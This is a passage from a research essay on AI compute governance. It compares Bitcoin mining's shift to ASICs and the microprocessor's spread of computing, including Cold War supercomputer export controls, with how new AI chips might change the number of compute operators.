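In Arnosti and Weinberg's 2022 model, the effect of a new chip depends on whether it reduces hardware or operating costs. Suppose each of the five miners has hardware costs of 0.6 per unit. The rest is operating costs, which are 0.2 for the cheapest miner, 0.4 for each of the middle three, and 0.7 for the costliest. All five can buy the new chip.

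| New chip | Cheapest miner | Each of the middle three | Costliest miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 21% | 0% |
| Half the hardware price and half the operating costs | 37% | 21% | 0% |
| A tenth of the hardware price | 52% | 16% | 0% |
| A tenth of the operating costs | 23% | 20% | 17% |

A lower chip price makes mining more concentrated, because the miners differ in their operating costs, which become a larger part of the total. Mining becomes less concentrated if chips are cheaper to run. The difference between these two effects is smaller for operators A and B, whose costs differ mainly because A keeps its chips busier. If B took part, A's guaranteed share would be 40 percent with today's chip, 38 percent with one that used a tenth of the power, and 44 percent with one at a tenth of the price.

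Some cryptocurrencies use puzzles designed to make ASICs less useful. In their 2022 paper, Arnosti and Weinberg argue that switching Bitcoin to such a puzzle might change who supplies the hardware, but that mining would probably remain concentrated wherever electricity and cooling are cheapest.

They also expect the company with the best hardware to sell it to its rivals in most cases, even if it mines too, because otherwise another supplier would. But in one of their examples, a miner with both the cheapest hardware and the lowest operating costs earns 44.4 percent of the prize if it keeps its hardware to itself and 43.8 percent if it sells. Google may have faced a similarly close choice before it began supplying TPUs to others.

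In Capponi and colleagues' model, a new chip helps smaller operators catch up if they can buy it on similar terms and the largest operators can't expand quickly. Those conditions might hold for a chip that dozens of factories could make, but they are less likely to hold for one that needs TSMC's newest process, because the hyperscalers could reserve most of the supply.

Market share data can't easily show which model is more accurate. Under Arnosti and Weinberg's formula, Google's share of about 25 percent and CoreWeave's of about 4 percent would mean that Google's costs were 22 percent lower than CoreWeave's. That is plausible, but Google could also be larger because it started earlier or had more cash to spend. To choose between these explanations, we would need each operator's costs, which companies don't publish.

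Neither paper tests its model on a change of hardware type. Capponi and colleagues' data start in 2017, about four years after the first mining ASICs appeared, so the new machines in their data were mostly better versions of the old ones. A new kind of AI chip could be a much bigger change, requiring different software, factories and skills, none of which the models include.

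## What happened to Bitcoin mining when special-purpose chips replaced GPUs

Bitcoin miners first used ordinary computer processors, then GPUs, then reprogrammable chips, and finally ASICs, which are chips that can only mine.

Each guess in Bitcoin's puzzle is a calculation called a hash. A machine takes a proposed block of transactions, adds an arbitrary number and puts the result through a fixed formula. If the output is low enough, the miner wins the block; otherwise the machine changes the number and tries again. No guess depends on any other, so two machines on different continents are as useful as two in the same rack, and neither needs much data. Anyone with more than half of the world's hash rate, the number of guesses per second, could rewrite recent entries in the ledger, so researchers have paid close attention to how many miners there are.

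### From ordinary processors to ASICs

When Bitcoin started in 2009, anyone with a computer could mine it, but few people did. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* for its electricity index roughly estimates that the whole network had fewer than 85 processors just before July 2010. That October, a programmer released code for mining on GPUs. According to The Next Web (2018), nearly anyone with a few hundred dollars could then take part, and many gamers already owned a suitable card.

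FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure, followed in 2011. Manufacturers announced the first mining ASICs in 2012 and delivered them in 2013.

| Hardware | In use from | Speed of one example, in million hashes per second | Energy per billion hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2009 | 10 | 9,000 joules |
| GPU | 2010 | 3.6 | 3,900 joules |
| FPGA | 2011 | 800 | 50 joules |
| Early ASIC | 2013 | 300,000 | 0.6 joules |

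The CPU figures come from *An Analysis of Energy Consumption and Carbon Footprints of Cryptocurrencies* (2022), and the other rows use the devices listed in *Modeling and Simulation of the Economics of Mining in the Bitcoin Market* (2016). The GPU in the table is weak. Better GPU setups used less than a tenth as much power as CPU mining, according to *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013).

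One early ASIC did the work of 375 FPGA boards with about 1 percent of the electricity. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020) estimates that efficiency then doubled about every ten months until 2020. By 2024 the best machine needed 0.012 joules per billion hashes, about a fiftieth of what the early ASIC used.

Faster machines don't increase the total rewards, so older ones earn less. Suppose a GPU earns $1 a day and uses 30 cents of electricity. If ASICs quadruple the total hash rate and the price of bitcoin stays the same, the GPU earns 25 cents a day, which is less than its electricity costs, so its owner should switch it off.

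### The first sign of fewer miners

There is little evidence about how many people mined bitcoin with GPUs. *Bitcoin Mining Decentralization via Cost Analysis* (Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun, 2016) uses statistics from one mining pool, a service through which miners combine their work and share the rewards. The number of miners in that pool peaked just before FPGAs went on sale and then declined.

The decline therefore began more than a year before the first ASICs arrived. FPGAs could have started it, but the price of bitcoin also fell by more than 90 percent between June and November 2011, which would have driven out many miners whatever hardware they used. Miners who switched to a competing pool would also look like they had quit.

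Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun have better evidence on what mining cost once ASICs had taken over. They divided miners by how much electricity they could use:

| | Hobbyist | Semi-professional | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Up to 10 kilowatts | 50–250 kilowatts | 1 megawatt or more |
| Machines | 1–7 | 30–150 | 500 or more |
| Initial investment | $3,000–9,000 | $40,000–200,000 | Over $1 million |

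Professionals got a discount of only about 1.5 percent on their machines. They also spent more than half of their investment on other things, such as cooling and power equipment, compared with 20 percent for hobbyists, so hobbyists got more computing power per dollar invested. Professionals' advantage was cheap electricity. The wholesale price in New York averaged 3.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, but was available only to customers that needed at least 1 to 3 megawatts. Miners told Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun that 4 cents was about the most they could afford.

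ASICs hurt small miners by making the GPUs they already owned useless for mining Bitcoin. The ASICs they had to buy instead had no other use, so miners had to earn back the price by mining, in competition with people who paid less for electricity. Some chip makers also kept machines and mined with them. Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun say this is why professionals controlled most of the hash rate by 2016.

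### Who controls what in mining

Claims about concentration in mining often mix up pools, mining companies, machine owners and chip makers. Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias (2022), in *SoK*, measure concentration separately for hardware manufacturers, cloud hosts, machine owners and pool leaders.

Pools exist because a small miner working alone might wait years to win a block. The pool's operator usually chooses which transactions go into a block, which is a real power, but doesn't own the machines. Miners can move to another pool almost at once. A pool with 30 percent of the hash rate is therefore more like a broker than a hyperscaler. (Some pools that look independent also use blocks prepared by another pool, so there are fewer independent decision makers than there are pools.)

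A mining company runs the sites and buys the electricity, much like an operator of AI data centers. It may own the machines or host them for customers. Cambridge Judge Business School surveyed 49 mining companies that together had 48 percent of the world's hash rate in June 2024, an average of about 1 percent each. By comparison, Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

Chip making is far more concentrated than mining. In the same survey, Bitmain had made 82 percent of the machines, weighted by hash rate, MicroBT 15 percent and Canaan 2 percent. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 6,950. Bitmain's share is close to Nvidia's in AI chip design, yet dozens of companies run the mining machines.

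### Following the payouts

The best evidence on machine owners comes from Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*. Bitcoin's public ledger shows pools paying their miners, but it shows only addresses, not names. Makarov and Schoar traced these payments for 16 of the 20 largest pools, writing a separate program for each. They left out the other four because their payments were mixed with those of a currency exchange. The 16 pools earned about 60 percent of all mining rewards in 2015 and nearly 90 percent by the end of 2020.

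They found that the top 10 percent of miners controlled 90 percent of the capacity, and that the top 0.1 percent, about 50 miners, controlled close to half. Allowing for the pools they couldn't trace, they estimate that the largest 55 to 60 miners had at least half of the capacity at the end of 2020.

Between 2015 and 2017, fewer than 50 miners usually made up half of Bitcoin's mining capacity. At the beginning of 2018, after a steep rise in the price of bitcoin, it took as many as 250. By the end of 2020 the number was below 50 again. Concentration also rose after July 2016 and May 2020, when Bitcoin's software halved the reward for each block. Makarov and Schoar conclude that large miners mostly keep mining while small ones enter and leave as the price changes.

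Counting miners by address could understate or overstate concentration. About half of the capacity belonged to miners who had their rewards sent directly to an exchange. Makarov and Schoar had to treat each of those addresses as a separate miner, so an owner with ten addresses counts as ten miners, and the true concentration may be higher. But a company that collects rewards for many customers may look like a single large owner.

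These data can't show what ASICs did to Bitcoin, because they begin in 2015, two years after ASICs arrived. Mining with GPUs may have been quite unequal too. But the data show that the number of miners needed to make up half of the capacity can rise fivefold and fall back while the type of hardware stays the same.

### When ASICs reached Zcash

Zcash, a smaller cryptocurrency, allows a closer comparison of mining before and after ASICs. Its designers chose a puzzle meant to favor GPUs so that mining would stay spread out. This worked until May 2018, when Bitmain announced an ASIC for the puzzle. In early June, Bitmain and a competitor began shipping machines 10 to 30 times as efficient as GPUs.

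Biryukov and Feher, in *Portrait of a Miner in a Landscape*, counted the miners that appeared in Zcash pools each day:

| Miners recorded per day | Mid-April 2018 | End of November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, probably with one computer | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Medium | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| All | about 60,000 | about 13,000 |

The total fell by 78 percent in seven and a half months. According to the figures, almost no miners were outside the first two groups in April, but about 4,000 were in November, so the number of large miners seems to have grown while the others left.

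The comparison could have been spoiled if companies had been secretly running ASICs before the announcement. Biryukov and Feher checked for this by estimating how much of the mining was done by GPUs. The most popular GPU mining programs spent about 2 percent of their time mining for the programs' developers, so Biryukov and Feher found the developers' addresses and multiplied their income by 50. They estimated that GPUs did 80 percent or more of the mining until May 2018. The estimate fell sharply after the ASICs shipped, and by the end of the year there were probably no GPU miners left.

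The number of miners is less reliable than it looks because it is based on addresses, and one owner can use several. A GPU miner with several computers could have used a different address for each, although Biryukov and Feher think this was uncommon. Large miners could do the same. In early June 2018, an unidentified miner appeared with close to 40 percent of Zcash's computing power. Two weeks later that power was split between two addresses, and later among more, though probably all of them had the same owner.

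The market was also falling, and Zcash lost more than half of its value during the period. A GPU's earnings halve whether the coin's price halves or the network's total computing power doubles, so some small miners would have left even without ASICs, as they did in Bitcoin when its price fell.

However, a falling price can't be the main reason miners left, because total computing power would then have fallen too, and it rose steeply from June onward. Miners also began leaving in the month the ASICs shipped. ASICs probably caused most of the departures, but there is no way to say how many, since nobody has a similar count of miners for a coin that had the same price fall and no ASICs.

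ASICs drove small miners out of Zcash, but those miners still had their GPUs and could use them to mine another coin. Many GPU owners had already switched coins before, when Ethereum or Zcash became more profitable.

### China's ban

Governments began regulating mining in earnest after ASICs had turned it into an industry, most of which was in China. Makarov and Schoar estimated from the exchanges where miners sold their coins that China's share was 60 to 80 percent between 2015 and mid-2017. Fortune (2021), citing Cambridge's figures, reported that China's share fell from more than 75 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021.

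An accident showed how exposed these miners were. In April 2021 a coal mine in Xinjiang flooded, and the authorities cut the region's electricity for a weekend. Bitcoin's global hash rate fell by more than 35 percent. Makarov and Schoar identified 804 miners that lost over half their capacity, and 608 of them were back within a week.

In June 2021, the Chinese government banned mining. It closed 26 large sites in Sichuan, and industry analysts estimated that more than 70 percent of the country's capacity went offline in one week. The world's hash rate reached a low of 57 exahashes per second on June 27. But miners moved abroad quickly, and by late December the hash rate had almost fully recovered, to 194 exahashes per second. The United States benefited most, and by the end of August it had 35.4 percent of the total, more than twice its share in April, according to *U.S. leapfrogs China to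 become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021).

China's reported share of Bitcoin mining was zero in July and August 2021, but 22.3 percent in September and still 21.1 percent in January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The center regards this as strong evidence of underground mining, but doesn't believe that so much of it appeared within a month, because finding or building that many hidden sites would take longer. More likely, many Chinese miners never stopped, but disguised their location in the first months after the ban and then became less careful.

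The reported zero for China was almost certainly wrong, and nobody knows how far the country's share really fell. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* for its mining map, three or four pools look up their miners' internet addresses and report totals for each country. Those pools cover only 32 to 38 percent of the world's hash rate, and the center assumes that the rest is distributed in the same way. Miners can also make their connection appear to come from another country. Germany and Ireland together had about 5 percent of the hash rate on the map, although the center knows of no significant mining in either.

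The fall in the world's hash rate is firmer evidence that the ban had a large effect, because it doesn't depend on where miners say they are. But analysts can't use it to calculate China's share precisely. They infer the hash rate from how quickly miners find blocks, which depends partly on luck, so the estimate for a single day can be well off.

The Cambridge map stops in January 2022. The latest estimate comes from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China third in June 2026, with 12.2 percent of the world's hash rate, about 115 exahashes per second, behind the United States with 36.7 percent and Russia with 17.2 percent. Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power* reports that Luxor combines data from mining pools with data on machine sales and the use of its software. This is more evidence than Cambridge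 had, but hidden miners have reason to conceal all of it. According to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025), the public data don't show where in China the miners operate.

Estimates vary widely even for countries where mining is legal. In the 2024 survey by Cambridge Judge Business School, 75 percent of the reported mining was in the United States, but the survey reached American companies much more easily than others and collected no data from China. Another estimate cited in the survey puts the American share at 36 percent.

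If Luxor's figure of 115 exahashes per second is roughly right, illegal mining in China would use about 1.4 gigawatts even with the most efficient machines of 2024. That is more than the computing equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle site uses. A single site of that size would be impossible to hide, but Cambridge describes the underground industry as small, scattered sites that often use off-grid electricity. If each site used 1 megawatt, there would be about 1,400 of them.

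The facility lever fails in this situation, where there are many owners and small sites. Frontier AI would be much harder to hide in this way. A 1-megawatt site holds about 800 H100s, so the 38,000 needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would fill nearly fifty such sites. Unlike mining sites, which never need to communicate with one another, these would have to work together on one model, which requires some form of decentralized training.

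### The American survey that failed

The US government tried a much milder measure than a ban. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistics agency, ordered 82 mining companies to report how much electricity they used. The agency estimated that mining took between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity, and wanted a more precise figure. It used an emergency procedure that let it skip the usual public comment period.

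Riot Platforms, a large mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued in February. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. About a week later the agency agreed to abandon it, destroy the answers it had already received, and ask for public comment before trying again.

The agency easily found the companies, and 82 were few enough to survey. It failed because it probably couldn't justify its procedure in court, and because two opponents were ready to pay for a lawsuit that would benefit the whole industry.

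### How far the comparison with AI goes

Mining fits poorly with premise 3, the claim that what keeps operators few doesn't depend on the type of hardware. In Zcash it clearly did, since tens of thousands of people could mine with GPUs and most of them could not compete with ASICs. But the switch to ASICs left fewer and larger miners, while the change that would threaten compute governance is one that leads to more and smaller operators.

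Frontier AI could hardly repeat this shift. Mining started out dispersed among people with gaming cards at home, whereas seven companies already own nearly all the compute that frontier developers use, so a new chip would have no hobbyists to drive out. Mining therefore gives little reason to expect specialized chips to concentrate AI further, though it is a good reason to doubt that such chips spread computing power out by themselves.

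Mining is more useful for judging what would happen if AI chips no longer needed fast links. Mining machines have never needed them, so the task itself doesn't force miners to build large sites or companies. About 50 miners still ended up with half of the capacity, probably because cheap electricity and early access to new machines favor large buyers on any hardware, as the contest models assume. In AI, three or four companies own half of the compute. The need for links could explain part of that difference, but AI also takes far more capital per site, so mining can't show how much the links matter. It suggests that without the need for fast links, AI compute might spread to dozens of owners rather than millions, though even dozens would make split training runs harder to detect.

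Prices may also affect who owns AI compute, as they did with mining. Small miners multiplied when bitcoin was expensive and left when its price fell. Neoclouds have multiplied during a shortage of AI chips and rising rental prices. If the comparison holds, ownership of AI compute is more spread out now than it would be after a crash, when companies that had borrowed to buy chips might have to sell them to the hyperscalers. However, long contracts with customers such as Microsoft would protect some neoclouds, and miners have no equivalent.

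Some miners are now changing hardware again, from mining ASICs to AI chips. Philpot reports that publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, and that some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue from this work. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which sponsor data centers for Anthropic, all began as Bitcoin miners. Their old machines can't run AI models, but their land and grid connections are as valuable as ever, which supports the view that access to power keeps its value longer than any particular chip. However, these companies haven't become large operators of AI compute, since they supply only the buildings at Anthropic's sites.

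## When the microprocessor spread computing out

General-purpose computing spread from a few large owners to many small ones, the opposite of what happened when Bitcoin mining hardware changed. In the 1950s a computer filled a room, and only governments, universities and large companies had one. By the mid-1990s manufacturers were selling tens of millions of personal computers a year. A new kind of chip, the microprocessor, made this possible. This shift is therefore the strongest historical case against premise 3, the claim that what keeps operators few doesn't depend on the type of hardware.

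### Grosch's law

In 1953 the computer scientist Herb Grosch proposed that a computer's power grows with the square of its price:

power = k × price², so cost per unit of power = 1 ÷ (k × price),

where k is a constant that rises as technology improves. A computer that costs ten times as much is a hundred times as fast, and each calculation costs a tenth as much.

Under this law, sharing saves a lot of money. If ten departments each spend $100,000 on a computer of their own, they have ten units of power between them. If they buy one computer for $1 million, they have a hundred. In Arnosti and Weinberg's contest model with returns to scale, an exponent of 2 leaves room for at most two competitors. (Real computers had a maximum size, so the advantage ran out at some point.)

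The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reanalyzes data on computers from 1953 to 1961 and finds economies of scale close to those Grosch described. But prices show only what manufacturers chose to charge, and IBM, which dominated the market, could have set its prices to make larger machines look like bargains.

### How small computers caught up

Minicomputers, which cost tens of thousands of dollars instead of millions, spread through laboratories and factories in the 1960s and 1970s. The microprocessor, which puts a whole processor on one chip, then made computers cheap enough to put on a desk.

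Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, grouped computers by size and power and found that the law still seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. A large mainframe could be a better buy than a small one without being a better buy than a roomful of microcomputers. Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, found no economies of scale, so twice the money bought twice the power. The two studies disagree about whether a large machine is a better buy than a small one of the same kind, but neither supports a general rule that one central computer is cheaper than many small ones.

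In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch argued that a $5,000 desktop computer does little useful work until its owner adds disks, memory, printers and software, and that his law holds again for the complete system. He was right that a processor is only part of what an owner pays for, but most buyers chose the small machines anyway. According to The Shape of Code, microprocessors had wiped out mainframes and minicomputers by the early 1990s.

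Microprocessors did not entirely wipe out the mainframe. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) says that people had exaggerated its demise, but puts the market for personal computers at $75 billion and the market for small and medium workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists) at $30 billion.

Microprocessors were cheap because manufacturers made so many of them. If a processor costs $1 billion to develop, that comes to $100 per chip for a company that sells 10 million and $1 million per chip for one that sells a thousand. The economies of scale had moved from the computer's owner to the chip's maker. As more people came to own computers, processor design became concentrated in a few companies, most of them American.

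Even supercomputers came to use microprocessors. *The marketplace for high performance computers* (1999) describes how machines that combined many microprocessors succeeded in the early 1990s because they offered more performance for the price. By 1995, a single-processor workstation could match one processor of a late-1980s Cray supercomputer.

### Export limits that followed the market

The spread of computing was a problem for an earlier form of compute governance, in which the United States and its allies kept advanced computers from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. American companies made nearly all the supercomputers, and Goodman and colleagues report few cases in which an adversary secretly obtained one. After Japanese companies entered the market, the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to control exports jointly.

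At first the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced it with a threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. Officials calculated a computer's rating from its hardware, mainly how fast its processors could carry out instructions and the length of the numbers they handled. The rating ignored software and gave little weight to how quickly data moved around the machine.

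| Announced | Threshold in Mtops |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1993 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1995 onward are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers faced lower limits until August 2000. Between 1991 and 2002 the threshold rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every 13 months.

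The government usually raised the threshold because ordinary products were reaching it. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee complained that the company's products now counted as supercomputers. In August 2000 the administration set the threshold at 28,000 Mtops because it expected computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. Intel's Itanium chip reportedly prompted the 2002 increase, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). A popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at 190,000 Mtops, exactly the new threshold.

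Each increase also released computers with military uses. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, counted 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 Mtops, the new threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that 47 of them ran on computers above the old threshold of 20,000. Some might have worked on slower machines too, so the count doesn't show how much the United States gave up. The president's report to Congress discussed only 22 of the 172, although the law required it to cover them all.

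### When a government can control a computer

Goodman and colleagues asked whether any threshold was still worth enforcing. A government can't enforce a threshold below the speed of the most powerful computer whose spread it can't control, and it gains little from one so high that machines below it can run every militarily important task. In mid-1995 they put the lowest enforceable threshold at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, and found a group of important applications starting at about 7,000. They expected that minimum to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, so a threshold low enough to restrict those applications would be enforceable for two years at most.

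To find the lower limit, they had to decide what makes a computer controllable at a tolerable cost. They used six tests:

- **Size.** A large machine that needs liquid cooling and a special power supply is harder to move or hide.
- **Age.** Owners sell old machines, and the vendor may not know where they go. Goodman and colleagues assumed that governments lose control of a popular model about two years after it first ships.
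- **Number installed.** A vendor can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand.
- **Sales channels.** A vendor that sells directly knows its customers. One that sells in bulk to dealers may not.
- **Entry price.** Many university and corporate departments could buy a machine for less than about $500,000 without special approval, so the market below that price was much larger.
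- **Scalability.** If owners can add processors themselves, they can buy a small computer legally and turn it into one that would have needed a license.

Silicon Graphics' computers did badly on the last test. In 1994 a model with two processors cost $128,000 and one with the maximum of 18 cost $1.2 million. The owner of the small model could add processor boards without the company's help, so the company might know where the computer was but not how powerful it had become. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, from a congressional investigation of technology transfers to China, describes a similar loophole: a buyer could order a machine just below the 7,000 threshold and later add processors that were too slow to require notice on their own.

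Sales through distributors were also a problem. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a license. The computer later went back to the United States.

Officials struggled to inspect so many exported computers. GAO reported that the United States approved exports of 4,092 high-performance computers to sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 to China. Officials were supposed to visit such computers after delivery, but *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that they had finished checking 104, or 27 percent, of the 390 exported in fiscal 1998. Those 104 were where they should have been, but an unfinished check had found two others that might have gone to a military user.

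GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the 1995 study lacked evidence for its claims that the machines were available worldwide and that governments didn't have the resources to control them. The tests are also partly a matter of judgment, because nobody can say exactly how many machines or dealers are too many.

### Combining small machines

Buyers could also get around the threshold by connecting computers that were each below it. Goodman and colleagues wrote that such a cluster is only as controllable as its most controllable part, and a cluster of ordinary workstations might have no controllable part.

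They nevertheless refused to base the lower limit on clusters, because clusters were bad at some tasks. The networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse, in capacity and delay, than the links inside an integrated supercomputer. Clusters did well on jobs that could be divided into independent pieces, such as some image processing, but badly at weather prediction, where each part of the calculation needs results from the others. Many programs ran faster with 8 to 12 workstations, but few gained much from adding more.

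Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found that export controls were still viable but much weaker. It was increasingly hard to name an extremely important application that a country of concern would pursue and that controls could seriously delay. The Commerce Department's summary, reposted in Young's *HPC Report* (1998), mentioned a flourishing market in new and used machines, some available by mail order, and better links between computers.

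By 2000 GAO considered the system ineffective. People had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the new threshold. One of the clusters GAO pictured was at a research center in India, a country subject to the limits. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that running a cluster was harder than building one, since without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. And because Mtops took little account of the links between machines, a cluster's rating exaggerated what it could do on tasks whose parts had to exchange data often. GAO therefore had good evidence that the limits couldn't keep raw computing power from a determined buyer, but weaker evidence about any particular weapons program.

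Some supercomputers remained easy to control. In June 1995 at least 250 installations were above the lower limit, and the biggest cost more than $10 million each and needed the vendor's experts. But the controls lost much of their value because most military applications ran on smaller machines. Many of those applications needed less than 1,000 Mtops.

### An AI rack and a frontier data center

The 1995 tests give different results for AI hardware depending on whether one applies them to a rack or a whole site. A rack such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 GPUs and provides about 180 H100-equivalents.

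| Test | AI rack | Frontier data center |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over a ton, about 120 kilowatts, liquid cooling; fits in a truck | Hundreds of megawatts; can't move |
| Age | Owners can resell it after a few years | Chips change, but the site and its grid connection stay |
| Number | Chips sold by the end of 2025 would fill about 110,000 | More than 60 very large sites, some unfinished |
| Sales channels | Server makers, distributors and resellers | A long project involving utilities, builders and lenders |
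| Entry price | A few million dollars; much less for a single server | About $44 billion per gigawatt of server power |
| Scalability | About 280 racks equal 50,000 H100s | Sites can work together, but over slower links |

A data center passes nearly every test. There are about 60 very large sites, well below the 200 machines at which even the most cautious companies in 1995 expected trouble. An operator doesn't need a chip vendor's permission to expand a site, but does need more electricity.

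A rack does much worse on these tests. It resembles a 1995 supercomputer in its power and cooling, but a 1995 workstation in how many there are and how they are sold. Goodman and colleagues didn't say how much weight each test should get, so the tests alone can't show which resemblance matters more. Smuggling suggests that numbers and sales channels do. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China is equivalent to 1,700 to 8,900 of these racks, although smugglers often moved smaller servers, which are easier to hide.

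This difference supports rules for operators alongside today's controls on chip sales. But the experience of the 1990s suggests a limit to what data center rules can do. The largest sites could remain easy to find and inspect while a growing number of dangerous tasks could be done on a few racks. A single rack can already run a large model, although training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands.

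### Why computing became concentrated again

From the 2000s, companies moved much of their computing into cloud data centers. Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006. These data centers used much the same kinds of processors as desktop computers, so concentrating computing this time didn't require a new type of hardware.

The economies of scale in today's large computing systems don't depend on Grosch's law, under which the saving came from using a bigger machine. The Shape of Code attributes them to bulk discounts and to fixed costs that owners spread over many computers. In the cloud, the saving therefore comes from one company owning a great many small machines.

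Large owners could also keep their computers busier. Goodman and colleagues noted that most workstations sat idle at night and on weekends. An office computer used 40 hours a week is busy at most 24 percent of the time. A cloud server that is busy 80 percent of the time does more than three times as much work with the same chip.

Faster networks let customers use a distant computer almost as if it were in the same room. Popular tasks also changed. A word processor needs only one person's documents, but a search engine needs an index of the web, which is far too big for a desktop computer. One copy of that index can serve millions of people. These causes all developed together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. People also kept buying personal computers and, later, smartphones, so computing spread to billions of small devices even as it became concentrated in data centers.

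### When new hardware spreads computing out

Premise 3 is false as a general rule about computing, because the microprocessor greatly increased the number of computer owners. But it did so under two conditions: small machines became cheaper per operation than large ones, and they could run the tasks people valued.

| Case | Were small machines cheaper per operation? | Did the task fit? | Result |
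|---|---|---|---|
| Office work in the 1950s | No | Rarely | Large shared computers |
| Office work in the 1980s | Yes | Yes | Desktop computers |
| Military computing in the 1990s | Yes | Often, but not for closely connected calculations | Many tasks escaped the controls |
| Web search in the 2000s | Cheap to buy, but often idle | No | Large data centers |

The cost per operation includes electricity, staff and idle time as well as the price of the chip. In Bitcoin mining, for example, a miner's task fits on a single ASIC, but cheap electricity still gave large miners an advantage.

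Even when both conditions hold, the effect may not last. A cheap small machine removes the cost disadvantage of being small, but large companies can buy thousands of the same machine. Mainframe owners lost their advantage in the 1980s because a big computer was a different and more expensive product. Cloud companies avoided that problem by building big systems out of cheap small machines.

A task of fixed size eventually fits on a small computer, as designing a basic nuclear weapon did. But Goodman and colleagues observed that engineers who get a faster computer usually use it to solve a bigger problem. Frontier developers do the same when they train larger models on better chips, so the newest models may keep needing a large data center even as older ones become cheap to train.

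## Would today's large operators capture a new kind of AI hardware?

Microprocessors ruined several minicomputer makers, but Amazon and Google later built their data centers with these cheap chips. A new AI device could likewise hurt Nvidia and leave the hyperscalers as large as before, or it could bring in new operators. Research on who profits from inventions gives reasons to expect either outcome.

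### Why inventors often lose to bigger companies

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece asks why imitators often make more money from an invention than the inventor. One of his examples is EMI, a British music and electronics company that brought the CT scanner to the American market in 1973. Within about six years it had lost the lead to competitors such as General Electric, and soon after it left the business. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and General Electric was better able to provide them.

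Teece calls these things complementary assets. Their owners gain the most when the invention is easy to copy and the assets are hard to get elsewhere. For an AI chip, the main ones are sites, power, customers and software. A grid connection works with any chip, so a hyperscaler's power contracts give it leverage over an inventor only while power is scarce. If power were plentiful, the inventor could rent it from anyone. Much of the software, however, works with only one kind of chip, so someone has to rewrite it for a new one.

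Suppose a new chip would earn $10 billion if its inventor worked with a large operator, and $4 billion if the inventor had to find sites and customers alone. Working together adds $6 billion. If they split that equally, the inventor gets $7 billion and the operator $3 billion. But if the operator could earn $6 billion from a copy of the chip, it would accept no less than that from a deal, leaving the inventor with $4 billion.

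Who runs the chips matters more for compute governance than how the two companies divide the money. In this example, a large operator runs most or all of the chips either way, so an inventor can become rich without increasing the number of operators.

### When established companies fail

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied the American cement, airline and minicomputer industries in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986). They found that existing companies introduced most of the breakthroughs that built on what they already knew, while newcomers introduced most of those that made this knowledge worthless.

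In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen found that companies can also fail at a technology they understand well. Makers of disk drives for large computers knew how to make smaller drives, but their customers didn't want them because they held less data and cost more per megabyte. New companies sold the small drives to makers of minicomputers and later desktops. By the time the small drives had improved enough for the larger computers too, the new companies were ahead.

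Under each theory, the answer differs for chip vendors and operators. A chip that computes with light could make much of Nvidia's knowledge of circuit design useless. An operator would have to learn to maintain the new hardware and rewrite some software, but it would still know how to obtain power, build data centers and serve customers. The kind of change Christensen describes is a greater threat to operators, because a chip that works well in a phone or a car might first sell in a market where cloud companies have nothing to offer.

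### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google designed the TPU for its own data centers and has used it since 2015. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* attributes about three-quarters of Google's compute to TPUs. Those TPUs amounted to about 3.75 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice the compute OpenAI was using. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis, so the chips are good enough for frontier training. Google has therefore remained the largest operator while using a special-purpose AI chip in place of most GPUs.

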